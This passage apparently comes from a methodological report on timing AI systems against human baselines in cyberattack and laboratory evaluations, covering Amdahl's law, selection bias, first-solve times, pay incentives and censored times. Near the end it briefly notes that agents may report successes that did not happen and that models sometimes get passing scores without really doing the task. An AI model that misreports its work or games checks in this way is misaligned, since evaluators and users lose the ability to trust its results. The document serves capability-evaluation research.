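However, Murray and colleagues' models contain probabilities of success, not times, and the two can differ a lot. The researchers sometimes assumed that reconnaissance always succeeds, because otherwise the attack would never begin. Reconnaissance then has no effect on the odds of success, although Google's experts gave it nearly a fifth of the resources. Attackers also return to some tactics several times. The models use one joint probability for all the repeats, but an evaluator who wants a total time has to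 count each one.

Incident records don't easily show how long each step of an attack took. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025 as 14 days, but that figure covers the whole intrusion. For most steps, an evaluator will need timed exercises or estimates from people who do the work.

Even one long exercise that covers the whole operation does not remove the need for sampling, because a solver who gets stuck early never reaches the later steps. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete an AISI range about industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. AISI cautions that the failure does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. To measure the later steps, an evaluator can start some human and AI attempts from a prepared midpoint.

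### How slow steps limit the gain

Weights matter because, as AI speeds up some steps, the others soon take most of the time. Suppose an operation takes 40 hours, and AI makes 30 hours of that work ten times faster. Those 30 hours shrink to 3, the other 10 stay the same, and the operation now takes 13 hours. The overall speedup is 40/13, or about 3.1 times.

The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

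overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work gets done. In the example, p is 0.75 and s is 10. Even if AI did that work instantly, the overall speedup could not exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 4.

In laboratory work the limit can be much lower. If a biological procedure takes 20 days, including 14 days of unavoidable waiting, a tenfold speed-up of the other 6 days reduces the total to 14.6 days. The overall speed-up is about 1.4 times, and it would reach only 1.43 times if AI cut those 6 days to zero.

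The same formula shows that a benchmark covering one phase can overstate how much AI speeds up a whole attack. Rodriguez and colleagues observe that evaluators pay much attention to exploiting vulnerabilities, but this phase took an average of only 9.8% of the resources in their survey. If that average is typical, an AI that did all the exploitation instantly would reduce the labour in an attack by a factor of only 1.1. A tenfold speed-up in weaponization would reduce it by a factor of about 1.5.

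The formula assumes that AI leaves the rest of the operation unchanged, so it can overstate or understate the gain. If somebody has to spend 2 hours checking the AI's output in the 40-hour operation, the gain drops from 3.1 to 2.7. But AI might also increase the gain by removing a step or letting an attacker run several steps at once. In a laboratory, better advice could reduce the number of failed attempts, which an evaluator who times single rounds would miss. If a team needs two rounds of the 20-day procedure instead of three, it spends 40 days instead of 60, a gain of 1.5 without anybody working faster.

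### What each kind of task leaves out

Cyber evaluation tasks differ most in how much searching they require, how much irrelevant activity surrounds the target (noise), and whether anyone is defending the target.

| Kind of task | Search | Noise | Active defenders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short exercise | Almost none, since the task says what to do | None | None |
| CTF | Narrow, since the solver knows there is an answer | Little | Usually none |
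| Reproducing a known flaw | Little, if the solver knows where the flaw is | Real code, but no users | None |
| Cyber range | Wider, across many machines, often with a planted route | Some, but simulated | Sometimes |
| Live network | Full | Real users and old systems | Usually, though they may know about the test |

Search is probably the most important thing that the simpler tasks leave out. Somebody solving a CTF puzzle knows that it contains a weakness that a person can find in reasonable time, whereas an attacker facing an unfamiliar company doesn't know this and may spend days on machines that lead nowhere. In BountyBench, one of the two benchmarks that Murray and colleagues use, a small change in the task adds or removes the search. The benchmark contains 40 real flaws for which companies paid outside researchers, and a solver may have to detect, exploit or patch them. Only detection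 includes the search, so detecting a flaw and exploiting a known one need separate human times.

In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra's performance on short tasks carried over poorly to more realistic ones. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on short, well-defined tasks in network attack and vulnerability research. The average fell to 59% on scenarios with many stages. On real software and hardware with no planted flaw, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%. Although these figures measure success rather than speed, a speed ratio based on completed tasks would cover nearly all of the short tasks but little more than a third of the realistic ones. Difficulty was also hard to predict. The model solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular had expected to be hard but only 30% of those it had expected to be medium.

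*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved from public CTF tasks to its own ranges partly because CTFs were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly. Ranges still leave a lot out. Zorz reports that the Zero Energy range was small and had only automated defences, with no real users, no clutter from old systems and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

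The lack of defenders probably makes AI look faster than it would be in a real attack, since an agent that gains speed by issuing many commands may have to slow down to avoid notice. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on Irregular's evasion tasks was only 52%. RAND wants future tests to include active defenders. The experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* suggest that the defenders' effect depends on the scenario and on how good their actions are, so a task definition should also state who is defending, what tools they have, and what they may do.

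Tests on live networks are the most realistic and the hardest to repeat. The network changes from day to day, so no two solvers face quite the same one. Unlike attackers, testers also have the owner's permission and must avoid damage.

### How selection biases the ratio

Even a good mix of task types can give a biased ratio if the evaluator drops tasks for reasons connected with the result. Suppose one person and one AI system each attempt five tasks:

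| Task | Person | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 hours | 0.5 hours |
| B | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| C | 6 hours | 1.5 hours |
| D | 4 hours | Fails after 8 hours |
| E | Gives up after 16 hours | 2 hours |

The person needed 12 hours for the three tasks that both finished, and the AI needed 3, a ratio of 4. Adding task E, which would have taken the person more than 16 hours, raises the ratio to at least 5.6. If task D is added instead, and a person has to take over when the AI fails and spend the usual 4 hours, the ratio falls to about 1.1. With all five tasks, it is at least about 1.9. Counting only the tasks that both finish can therefore make the ratio too high or too low, and a reader who sees only the ratio of 4 cannot tell which.

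Human testers may all fail to finish a task for reasons other than its difficulty. The research group Epoch AI points out that METR's human testers completed only about half of the tasks that take an hour. Many of the failures came from missing expertise, interruptions or boredom, and the pay scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early. If evaluators drop the tasks that no human finished, their selection will partly reflect how patient the participants were.

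Studies leave out many tasks because an AI system could not attempt them in the test set-up. Rodriguez and colleagues gave their model 30 turns per challenge, each limited to one typed command, which rules out a phone call to an employee. Murray and colleagues looked at 24 benchmarks and found none suitable for social engineering (deceiving people into helping an attacker). A speed-up ratio measured on the remaining tasks therefore applies only to work that suits AI. In an extreme example from outside security, Epoch AI points out that a time horizon based on chess would have credited the AI systems of the early 1990s with tasks that take people hours or days.

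Benchmark designers also remove tasks that AI already does well. Murray and colleagues wanted benchmarks that current models could not fully solve, so that the scores would stay useful for later models. A speed claim based on such a benchmark leaves out some of the work on which AI is most reliable. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) estimates how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. The possible biases it lists include filtering tasks by outcome, the mix of tasks, and errors in human times.

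Public solutions bias the ratio in favour of AI. Competition tasks appeal to evaluators because many come with a record of how quickly the first team solved them, but the organisers often publish the solutions too. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the tasks that models solved in their tests were newer than the models' training data. Each new generation of models is more likely to have trained on the solutions to those tasks, and a model with web access may look them up. Human participants may also have seen a task before, so evaluators should ask them.

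Private tasks reduce the risk that a model has memorized the solutions. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 challenges from a library that its developer had withheld from the public. Using real software with undiscovered flaws, as Irregular did in its tests, reduces the risk further because there is no known solution to memorize. But nobody knows in advance whether such a challenge can be solved, or how long it would take a person.

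An evaluator can limit all these biases by writing the task list before anyone attempts the tasks, then publishing how many were dropped at each stage and why.

### Harmless stand-ins

Some attack work is too dangerous to time directly, particularly in biology, so evaluators have people do a harmless task that calls for similar work. The speed ratio from this stand-in applies to the real task only if the times with and without AI differ between the two tasks by about the same factor. Suppose the stand-in takes people 10 hours without AI and 2 hours with it, a ratio of 5. The real task might take 12 hours without AI and 6 with it, a ratio of only 2, even though the two tasks take similar time without AI.

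In laboratory work, there are several reasons to expect a stand-in task to give a different speedup ratio from the real task. A common teaching procedure has far more published guidance than a rare one, so AI advice about it is probably better. A model's safeguards may allow help with the stand-in but block help with the real task. Strict containment adds handling time to the real task that AI cannot shorten. Each of these would make the stand-in's ratio too high. But if the stand-in is so routine that people already do it quickly, AI has little time to save, and the ratio may be too low.

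Evaluators can check part of the inference from the harmless task to the real one by listing the steps of each, with the active and waiting time for every step, and asking specialists who did not design the study whether the two lists match. They can also measure uplift on a second harmless task that is closer to the real one. If the uplift ratio is 5 on the first task and 2 on the second, there is little reason to expect 5 on the real task. If the ratio stays near 5 across several tasks that differ from the first in the same ways the real one does, the evidence for a similar ratio on the real task is much stronger, though not proof.

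Stand-in tasks from a different kind of work need more justification. For attack steps that involve social engineering, Murray and colleagues used scores from hacking benchmarks and assumed that these gave some indication of AI's effect, which they list as a limitation. General ability may well improve both skills, but nobody doing a hacking benchmark spends time deceiving an employee, so the scores can't provide the human time needed to calculate a speedup for that task.

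## Choosing the people

Evaluators should time the people who would do the work if AI were not available. These are newcomers if a government fears that AI will let newcomers break into networks, and specialists if it fears that AI will speed up a hostile state's operations, because the state already employs specialists.

"Novice" and "expert" both need definitions. AISI grades its cyber tasks on a scale that starts at "technical non-expert", someone with some technical skill but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The top level, "expert", is for tasks that usually require deep security knowledge. A data analyst might be a fair stand-in for a newcomer to cybercrime but would be a poor one for an intelligence officer. The 157 participants in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* represented lower-skilled attackers, so their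 times could not serve as a baseline for a state's hackers.

### One AI time, four ratios

Suppose an AI system finishes a task in 30 minutes. For comparison, evaluators can time a novice, a working professional or a top specialist on the same task, or they can use the fastest team's time from a contest.

| Baseline | Human time | Speed ratio | When it is the right comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
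| Novice | 20 hours | 40 | The claim is about new attackers |
| Working professional | 5 hours | 10 | The claim is about ordinary criminal groups or security companies |
| Top specialist | 1.5 hours | 3 | The claim is about states |
| Fastest team in a large contest | 20 minutes | 0.67 | The claim is about beating the best human result |

Real times can differ almost as much. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, one task took the AI-assisted novice 7 hours. Self-described beginners averaged 3 hours on the same task, intermediates 1.69, advanced players 1 and experts 0.62. An AI that solved it in 15 minutes would be 12 times as fast as the beginners but only 2.5 times as fast as the experts. These averages are rough because only 18 people attempted the task and they reported their own times.

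Even among strong contest teams, the measured speedup depends on which teams the evaluator includes in the baseline. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes an AI agent that scored its first 10,000 points in a contest about industrial systems at 1,846 points an hour. This was 76% faster than the average of the top ten teams and 37% faster than the average of the top five. The paper also reports that the agent reached 10,000 points in 5.42 hours, compared with 6.43 hours for "top human teams", which makes it only 19% faster. Perhaps that figure covers a different set of teams. By the end of the 48-hour contest, the agent had fallen behind the leading human team, with 18,900 points to 19,900.

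An AI's ranking against humans also depends on which teams are counted. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a contest in which 8,129 human teams registered but only 3,994 solved at least one task. The best AI agent came 859th, which is roughly the top tenth of registered teams but only about the top fifth of those that solved a task.

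Novices may not finish a task, which leaves no completion time for calculating a speed ratio. In RAND's research, the harder CTF tasks were very difficult for both novices and technical users, even with eight hours and help from August 2025 chatbots. When most novices fail, an evaluator can still compare success rates, but any speed ratio would describe only the few who finished.

### First solve times

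Contest records are an attractive source of human baselines because they are free and cover thousands of players. Cybench (Zhang et al.) uses them to report a first solve time for each of its 40 tasks, which is how long the first human team took to solve the task in the original contest. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes.

The first solve time is the minimum over all the teams, so it is usually far below the time of a typical team. Suppose that n teams attempt a task independently and that each has a probability F(t) of solving it within time t. The chance that at least one team has solved it by then is

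1 − (1 − F(t))ⁿ

The median first solve time among n teams is the time t at which F(t), the probability that any given team has solved the task by then, equals 1 − 0.5^(1/n). With 500 teams, F(t) is about 0.14%, so only about one team in 720 would beat that time.

To convert this to minutes, suppose the median team needs 4 hours and about two-thirds of teams take between 1.5 and 11 hours (a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow teams).

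| Teams attempting the task | Typical first solve time |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 54 minutes |
| 100 | 20 minutes |
| 500 | 12 minutes |
| 4,493 | 6.5 minutes |

The last two rows use contest sizes close to those of the smallest and largest contests from which Cybench took its tasks. An AI that took 10 minutes would be faster than the first human team in the smaller contest but slower than the first in the larger one, even though the task and the players' skill were the same. First solve times from different contests are therefore not comparable.

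In real contests, unlike in this model, many teams never attempt a given task, which makes the effective n smaller. If the clock starts when the contest opens, a team's solve time also includes any time it spent on other tasks first. This could make a first solve time too long, but with hundreds of teams, taking the minimum probably has a larger effect in the opposite direction.

First solve times rank tasks well by difficulty. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 solved most of the tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes but, without hints, none with longer times. First solve times are misleading when read as typical human times, as they were in a 2025 estimate of cyber time horizons.

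Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five sets of tasks and found that the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. METR's figure for software was about ten times as long. For Cybench, Peters mostly used first solve times as the human times. He then used Cybench tasks as reference points when he estimated, with AI assistance, the times for two other sets of contest tasks, so any error in the first solve times also affected those estimates. When a reader objected that first solve times are the fastest of a group, Peters agreed and wrote that this could be a significant reason for the low result.

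Petrov and Volkov's estimate from the same year supports that explanation. They used the median participant's time from first opening a task to submitting the answer, and found that AI could solve tasks that took about an hour by that measure. The result stayed at a similar order of magnitude whichever share of the top teams they counted as experts. The tasks and AI agents also differed, so the choice of human time may not explain the whole gap between 6 minutes and an hour.

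Peters's *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) announced a plan to pay a security professional for time estimates and reconcile them with first solve times where these exist. A later study by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, involved ten professional security experts and found a horizon of about three hours for newer models. Going from 6 minutes to three hours requires almost five doublings, which would take about 28 months at Lyptus's recent rate of one every 5.7 months. That is much longer than the gap between the studies. Better human times may explain part of the jump, but Lyptus also let the models use far more computing.

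### Teams and individuals

The first team to solve a contest task may have had several people working on it. If four people solve a task together in 30 minutes, they have spent 2 person-hours. An AI that takes 20 minutes is 1.5 times as fast in elapsed time, but the team's person-hours are 6 times the AI's running time. Contest records rarely show who worked on what, so an evaluator making a claim about a lone attacker should time people working alone.

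Several people also search more widely than one. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents at finding weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent, the researchers' own ARTEMIS, found 9 valid weaknesses and outscored nine of the ten people. But together the ten people found 49 different weaknesses, most of which only one or two people noticed, so the result does not show that ARTEMIS could replace a team.

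### Knowing the target

A person who already knows a system can be many times faster than an equally skilled outsider. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested this on problems from one of METR's own code repositories. The staff who maintain that code took 5 to 20 minutes on each of four problems. Outside contractors took 69 to 113 minutes, 5 to 18 times as long.

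On the simplest problem, adding comments to ten files, a maintainer took less than 5 minutes and a contractor took 93 minutes. An AI that took 10 minutes would be about nine times as fast as the contractor but less than half as fast as the maintainer. Four problems are a small sample. The contractors' work was also sometimes worse. On one problem, reviewers gave the contractor's solution 0.25 out of 1, so a finished solution would have taken longer.

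Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in a public set of software problems. Annotators had estimated that an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code would need less than 15 minutes for each of four problems. Contractors without that preparation took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, although the annotators may also have guessed too low.

In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, the blogger tuesdaybornwhale argues for using people who know the code as the baseline, because they do most real software work. For attacks, the right baseline depends on the attacker. Somebody breaking into an unfamiliar company resembles a contractor new to the code, while a disgruntled administrator or an intruder who has spent months inside the network is closer to a maintainer who knows it well.

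Evaluators should also check whether some participants know the target better than others. The top-scoring professional in Lin and colleagues' study had examined the university's network from outside before the official start. The researchers note that this sped up the participant's progress, so part of the participant's lead over ARTEMIS may have come from this preparation.

### How practice changes the baseline

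People also get faster at a type of work as they repeat it. Engineers in aircraft factories noticed in the 1930s that each doubling of the number of planes built cut the labour per plane by a roughly constant percentage. The usual formula for this learning curve is

Tₙ = T₁ × n^(log₂ r)

Here T₁ is the time for the first job, Tₙ is the time for the nth, and r is the fraction by which the time is multiplied whenever the number of jobs completed doubles. If the first job takes 10 hours and r is 0.8, the second takes 8 hours, the fourth 6.4, the eighth 5.1 and the sixteenth 4.1. An AI that always takes 1 hour would be 10 times as fast as this person on the first job but only 4.1 times as fast on the sixteenth. The 0.8 is only an illustration, and an evaluator should estimate r from the participants' own times on a series of similar tasks.

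The right point on the curve depends on how many jobs the attacker would do. For a single attack by a beginner, the time taken on the first job is appropriate. An attacker planning 16 similar jobs would need about 89 hours for all of them, compared with 16 hours for the AI, a ratio of 5.6. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that attackers who pursue a goal for a long time build up knowledge and learn from failed attempts. A claim about a patient novice should therefore use a baseline that includes the time spent learning.

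Practice can also make a participant's label misleading. The novice in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* was still fairly new to hacking when the comparison began, but had about six years of experience operating and engineering computer systems and had already worked through beginner tasks from another contest.

Professionals get out of practice, too. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts by METR's contractors and found that the contractors spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a particular kind of network connection. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A warm-up task in the same test environment would remove some of this delay. It should also refresh participants' skills if the attackers in the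 claim would be in practice.

### Recruiting and testing participants

Lin and colleagues found their ten professionals through referrals, security communities and professional organisations, and chose them using a questionnaire about education, certificates and published discoveries. All ten found at least one critical weakness, but their total scores ranged from 25 to 111 on a scale that gave more points for difficult and serious findings. ARTEMIS scored 95, 1.6 times the median person's score but less than the best person's. With a different ten professionals, it could easily have come first or fifth.

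An evaluator would learn more from a short skills test than from a CV, because the test measures what people can do now. Candidates could use the study's tools to attempt several timed tasks that are similar to the study's tasks but not included in it. The evaluator should set the boundaries between skill levels beforehand and publish the results of all candidates, including those who did not qualify.

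The test should sort people into skill levels, not just pick the fastest. Someone who does unusually well on a few short tasks has probably been a little lucky, and a group chosen only for speed would no longer represent working professionals. Contest rankings could also serve as the test, but if an evaluator uses the same contest to identify experts and to time them, the times will be too short, because finishing quickly helped those teams rank highly. Using rankings from an earlier contest avoids this.

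Long tasks are expensive, so evaluators tend to time few people on them. One unusually fast or slow person can then change the baseline a lot. AISI acknowledges that other experts could have been faster or slower than the ones it timed. It has only a few human times for the six longest tasks in the set it uses to estimate time horizons.

### Pay that rewards giving up

Suppose a participant earns $300 for each task solved and nothing for a failure. After three hours on a hard task, they estimate a 20% chance of solving it in another four hours, for an expected $15 an hour. A new task with a 60% chance of success in two hours has expected earnings of $90 an hour. Quitting the first task is sensible, even for someone who could have solved it eventually.

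Kwa and colleagues report that METR paid contractors bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other contractors. However, METR's pay scheme also rewarded giving up early. Lin and colleagues instead paid each participant a flat $2,000 and asked for at least 10 hours of work. A flat fee removes the reason to give up and switch tasks, but it also gives participants no reason to hurry.

For a timing study, a reasonable compromise might be hourly pay up to the time limit, a bonus for success that shrinks slowly over time, and no other paid task to switch to. A small pilot would show whether people still gave up early. Real attackers may expect a large ransom or answer to a superior, so participants who quit out of boredom are a poor model of them.

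### Were METR's contractors too slow?

Whether poor motivation slowed METR's participants matters beyond software, because Peters and Petrov and Volkov applied METR's method to cybersecurity. If it did, METR's human times are too long, and any speed ratio calculated from them is too high.

There is good evidence that motivation was a problem. METR paid its contractors for up to 8 hours on a task, so Kwa and colleagues would have expected a human time horizon of about 8 hours, but calculating it the same way as for AI gave only about 1.5 hours. In the recordings they reviewed, people also gave up on tasks that seemed within their ability. People who gave up so readily may not have worked at full speed on the tasks they did finish. In a later note, one of the main contributors to METR's time horizon paper accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster.

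The contractors, however, had about five years of relevant experience on average, and Kwa and colleagues think they were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. The bonus for beating other contractors also gave them a reason to work quickly.

METR's calculations also tend to shorten the human times. METR counts only successful attempts, and the METR note says the times would rise if a failure after some number of hours were treated as evidence that the task takes longer. METR also combines the successful times with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. An ordinary average would be about 25% higher.

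The two sides are partly discussing different measures, success rates and completion times. Poor incentives clearly lowered the contractors' success rate, as METR itself says. The case that they lengthened successful attempts is much weaker, because the speed bonus rewarded faster work and METR left out people who gave up. Knowledge of the code changed completion times by a factor of 5 to 18, so it probably matters more than motivation in explaining why METR's times might be wrong for a particular claim.

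METR could test the effect of motivation by randomly assigning contractors to its old pay scheme or to one that rewards persistence, and giving both groups the same tasks. If the group rewarded for persistence solved more tasks but took just as long on those that both groups solved, then poor motivation had lowered the success rate without making the recorded times too long.

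## Timing the work and counting the failures

Before the first attempt, evaluators have to decide when the clock starts and stops, and how to handle unfinished attempts. The second choice can change the result more than any other timing decision, because a large share of people fail hard tasks.

### Running the clock

The simplest rule is to start the clock when the participant first sees the task and stop it when the evaluator's check accepts the result. This includes time spent reading the instructions, which should count because an AI system has to read them too. If the check rejects an answer, the participant keeps working and the clock keeps running. Otherwise, a wrong answer after an hour would count as a failure, even if the same person could have found the right one ten minutes later.

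Using different stopping points for people and AI can produce a huge speedup ratio. Strike, a security company, advertises that its system reaches a confirmed weakness 130 times faster than a senior expert. It compares the one hour its system takes to confirm a first weakness with about 130 working hours, its estimate for a traditional deep test. But 130 hours is probably closer to the length of a whole test than to the time an expert needs to confirm a first weakness. The professionals in Lin and colleagues' study submitted weaknesses throughout the time they had, not just at the end. If Strike's expert confirmed a first weakness after 13 hours, the ratio would be 13.

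Pauses need a rule as well. Suppose an evaluator's log of one expert's day looks like this:

| Time | What happens | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9:00–10:10 | Reads the task and explores the target | 70 |
| 10:10–10:50 | Goes out while an automatic scan runs | 40 |
| 10:50–12:00 | Works through the results of the scan | 70 |
| 12:00–12:45 | Has lunch, with nothing running | 45 |
| 12:45–14:20 | Works, has one answer rejected, then submits the right one | 95 |

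The elapsed time is 5 hours 20 minutes, of which the expert worked for 3 hours 55 minutes. Active time rises to 4 hours 35 minutes if it includes the scan, just as an AI agent's active time would include waiting for its own tools. An AI that took 30 minutes would be 10.7 times as fast by elapsed time, 7.8 times by active time without the scan, and 9.2 times by active time with it. An evaluator who keeps a log like this can report all three ratios. The time limit also needs to specify which measure it uses, since eight hours of active time may take a person two days.

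Screen recordings are probably the best source for such a log. Lin and colleagues measured active time automatically, by checking whether participants had typed anything within a three-minute window, and found that active time did not correlate with success. This is perhaps because, as their recordings show, some participants started scans and came back later for the results, while others investigated by hand as the scans ran. Someone who read code for half an hour without typing would log almost no active time. Participants can also press a pause button and give a reason, which the evaluator can check against the recording.

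Evaluators should log interruptions to AI runs too. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs it needs to evaluate a model should take about a day, but equipment failures and faulty tasks often force it to restart some, and the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. If a server crash stops a run, the evaluator should record the delay separately, just as when a participant's computer breaks.

### Five experts and an eight-hour limit

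Most studies set a time limit. RAND gave its participants eight hours. METR also stopped most of its contractors at around eight hours, according to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a critique by someone who wrote a task for METR's HCAST collection. If a person reaches the limit without succeeding, their time is censored, which means the evaluator knows only that they would have needed longer.

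Suppose five experts attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Three succeed, after 2, 3 and 5 hours, and two are still working when the time runs out. An AI system does the task in 30 minutes. The speed ratio depends on how the evaluator treats the two experts who ran out of time:

| Method | Human time | Speed ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric mean of the successes | 3.1 hours | 6 |
| Kaplan–Meier median | 5 hours | 10 |
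| Mean from an exponential model | 8.7 hours | 17 |

The geometric mean leaves out the two unfinished attempts. It is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 5, or about 3.1 hours, while the ordinary average would be 3.3 hours.

The Kaplan–Meier method comes from medical statistics, where researchers have to estimate survival times although some patients are still alive when a study ends. It estimates S(t), the share of people who have not finished by time t:

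S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all success times tᵢ up to t

nᵢ is the number of people still working just before time tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number who finish at that time. One of five experts finishes at 2 hours, which leaves 80%. One of the remaining four finishes at 3 hours, which leaves 80% × 3/4 = 60%. One of the remaining three finishes at 5 hours, which leaves 40%. The median is the first time when half or fewer are still working, so it is 5 hours.

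This median would be 5 hours whether the other two experts needed 9 hours or 900. It is therefore robust, but it doesn't show how slow the slowest experts are. If only two of the five had succeeded, the evaluator could report only that the median was more than 8 hours.

The exponential model assumes that everybody still working has the same chance of finishing in the next hour, however long they have already worked. The estimated mean is then the total time worked divided by the number of successes:

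(2 + 3 + 5 + 8 + 8) / 3 = 26 / 3 = 8.7 hours

The assumption is rarely exactly right. The chance of finishing rises over time for people who make steady progress and may fall for people who are stuck. The estimate is also very imprecise with only three successes, since a 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 3 to 42 hours.

Part of the gap between 5 and 8.7 hours arises because 5 is a median and 8.7 is a mean. The exponential model's median is 6.0 hours. A lognormal model, which allows for a long tail of slow people, gives a median of about 5.7 hours and a mean of about 8.1 when fitted to the same five attempts. Both models' medians are nearly twice the geometric mean of the successes.

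The median is the better choice for a claim about a typical expert, but a claim about total labour over many jobs requires the mean, because total labour is the mean multiplied by the number of jobs. The evaluator can also set a lower bound on the mean without a statistical model. Counting each unfinished attempt as 8 hours gives an average of 5.2 hours for all five experts, and the true average must be higher. The AI is therefore more than 10 times as fast as the average of these five people.

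The Kaplan–Meier method and the two models assume that people stop for reasons unrelated to how much longer they would have needed. A fixed time limit meets this assumption, but giving up often doesn't. If one of the two unsuccessful experts had quit after 4 hours, the total time worked would fall from 26 to 22 hours and the exponential mean from 8.7 to 7.3, making the task look easier. Evaluators should ask people why they quit. They can also repeat the calculation as if everyone who quit because they were stuck had worked until the limit without succeeding.

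### Counting the AI's failures

An AI system's failed attempts take time as well. Suppose the system takes 30 minutes when it succeeds, but half of its attempts fail after an hour. Somebody who needs the task done has to start the system again after each failure, so the expected time to a success is

t_s + t_f × (1 − p) / p = 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.5 hours

Here t_s is the average length of a successful attempt, t_f is the average length of a failed one and p is the probability of success. The fraction (1 − p) / p is the average number of failures before the first success, and it rises quickly as p falls. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's industrial control range in 3 of 10 attempts, after the earlier version had failed to complete it. At that rate there are 2.3 failures for every success, and the expected time in the example would be 2.8 hours.

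The speed ratio now depends on whose failures the evaluator counts:

| | AI successes only (0.5 hours) | AI failures included (1.5 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human successes only (3.1 hours) | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Human failures included (8.7 hours) | 17.3 | 5.8 |

The same attempts can therefore support a claim that AI is twice as fast or 17 times as fast. Counting only the human failures gives the highest ratio, and counting only the AI's failures gives the lowest. Counting both gives 5.8, which is coincidentally close to the 6.2 from successes only.

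The 5.8 is usually the fairest of the four, because 8.7 hours and 1.5 hours both measure total working time per success. An employer who gave the task to a new expert whenever one reached the limit would also expect to use 8.7 hours of expert time per success, so that figure has a practical meaning even if the exponential model is wrong.

Retries can also run in parallel. If somebody starts two copies of the AI at once, stops both when either succeeds and restarts both if both fail, the expected elapsed time falls from 90 to 50 minutes. The copies' total running time rises slightly, to 100 minutes.

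All these calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, which is often untrue across a set of tasks. METR found that on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was therefore probably near one half, but retrying would apparently have been useless on a third of the tasks. An evaluator should calculate the expected time for each task separately and list the tasks that the AI never solved.

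Somebody also has to notice when an attempt has failed. In a CTF task, the secret string shows whether an attempt succeeded, but on a real network an agent may report a success that did not happen, so a person has to spend time checking. METR's reviewers look for runs in which a model got a passing score without really doing the task. Any they miss would make the AI look more reliable and faster than it is.

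A short run may mean that the agent gave up. In Lin and colleagues' study, an agent using OpenAI's Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and another, CyAgent, did so in just under two hours, while the human participants kept submitting findings. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, and attributed 16 of them to giving up too early. Evaluators can prompt an agent to continue if they count the extra time and encourage human participants in the same way.

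### METR's rules for human times

METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Kwa and colleagues collected 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and 286 (51%) succeeded. On tasks that take seconds, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. Because METR uses only the times from successful attempts, nearly half of the attempts at longer tasks had no effect on the human times.

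METR treats seven machine learning research tasks differently, fixing their length at eight hours. An AI passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for between seven and nine hours. This avoids censored times, since nobody has to finish the task. An evaluator could calculate a speed ratio by timing how long the AI takes to reach the same score.

In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main contributors explained that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so METR left those attempts out. Excluding an attempt is reasonable when the person lacked the necessary skills or their computer broke. It is less convincing when the person had to leave after six hours, because that person did need more than six hours. Survival methods such as Kaplan–Meier work best with this kind of interruption.

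The task contributor's critique shows how a cut-off can hide a large difference between tasks. Suppose one task takes people between 1 and 10 hours and another between 1 and 100, with every length in each range equally likely. If everybody has to stop at 8 hours, the successful times for both tasks are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours and average 4.5, although the true averages are 5.5 and 50.5 hours. But 78% of people would finish the first task in time and only 7% the second, so a study that reports times only for successful attempts should report each task's success rate alongside them.

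The choice of average has a smaller effect, but it grows with the spread of the times. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, the ordinary mean exceeds the geometric mean by a factor of

√(1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The 25% difference between the two averages of METR's times corresponds to a c of 0.75. On one task in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, players of intermediate skill took 7.67 hours on average with a standard deviation of 9.07, which would make the ordinary mean about 55% higher than the geometric mean.

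The January note estimates that different conventions for human times could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. A factor of 1.25 is small compared with the other uncertainty in METR's results. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. But the effect on a single task could be much larger. In the example of the five experts, three of whom succeeded, the human time changed by a factor of 2.8. How much METR's own times would rise depends on how long its failed attempts lasted.

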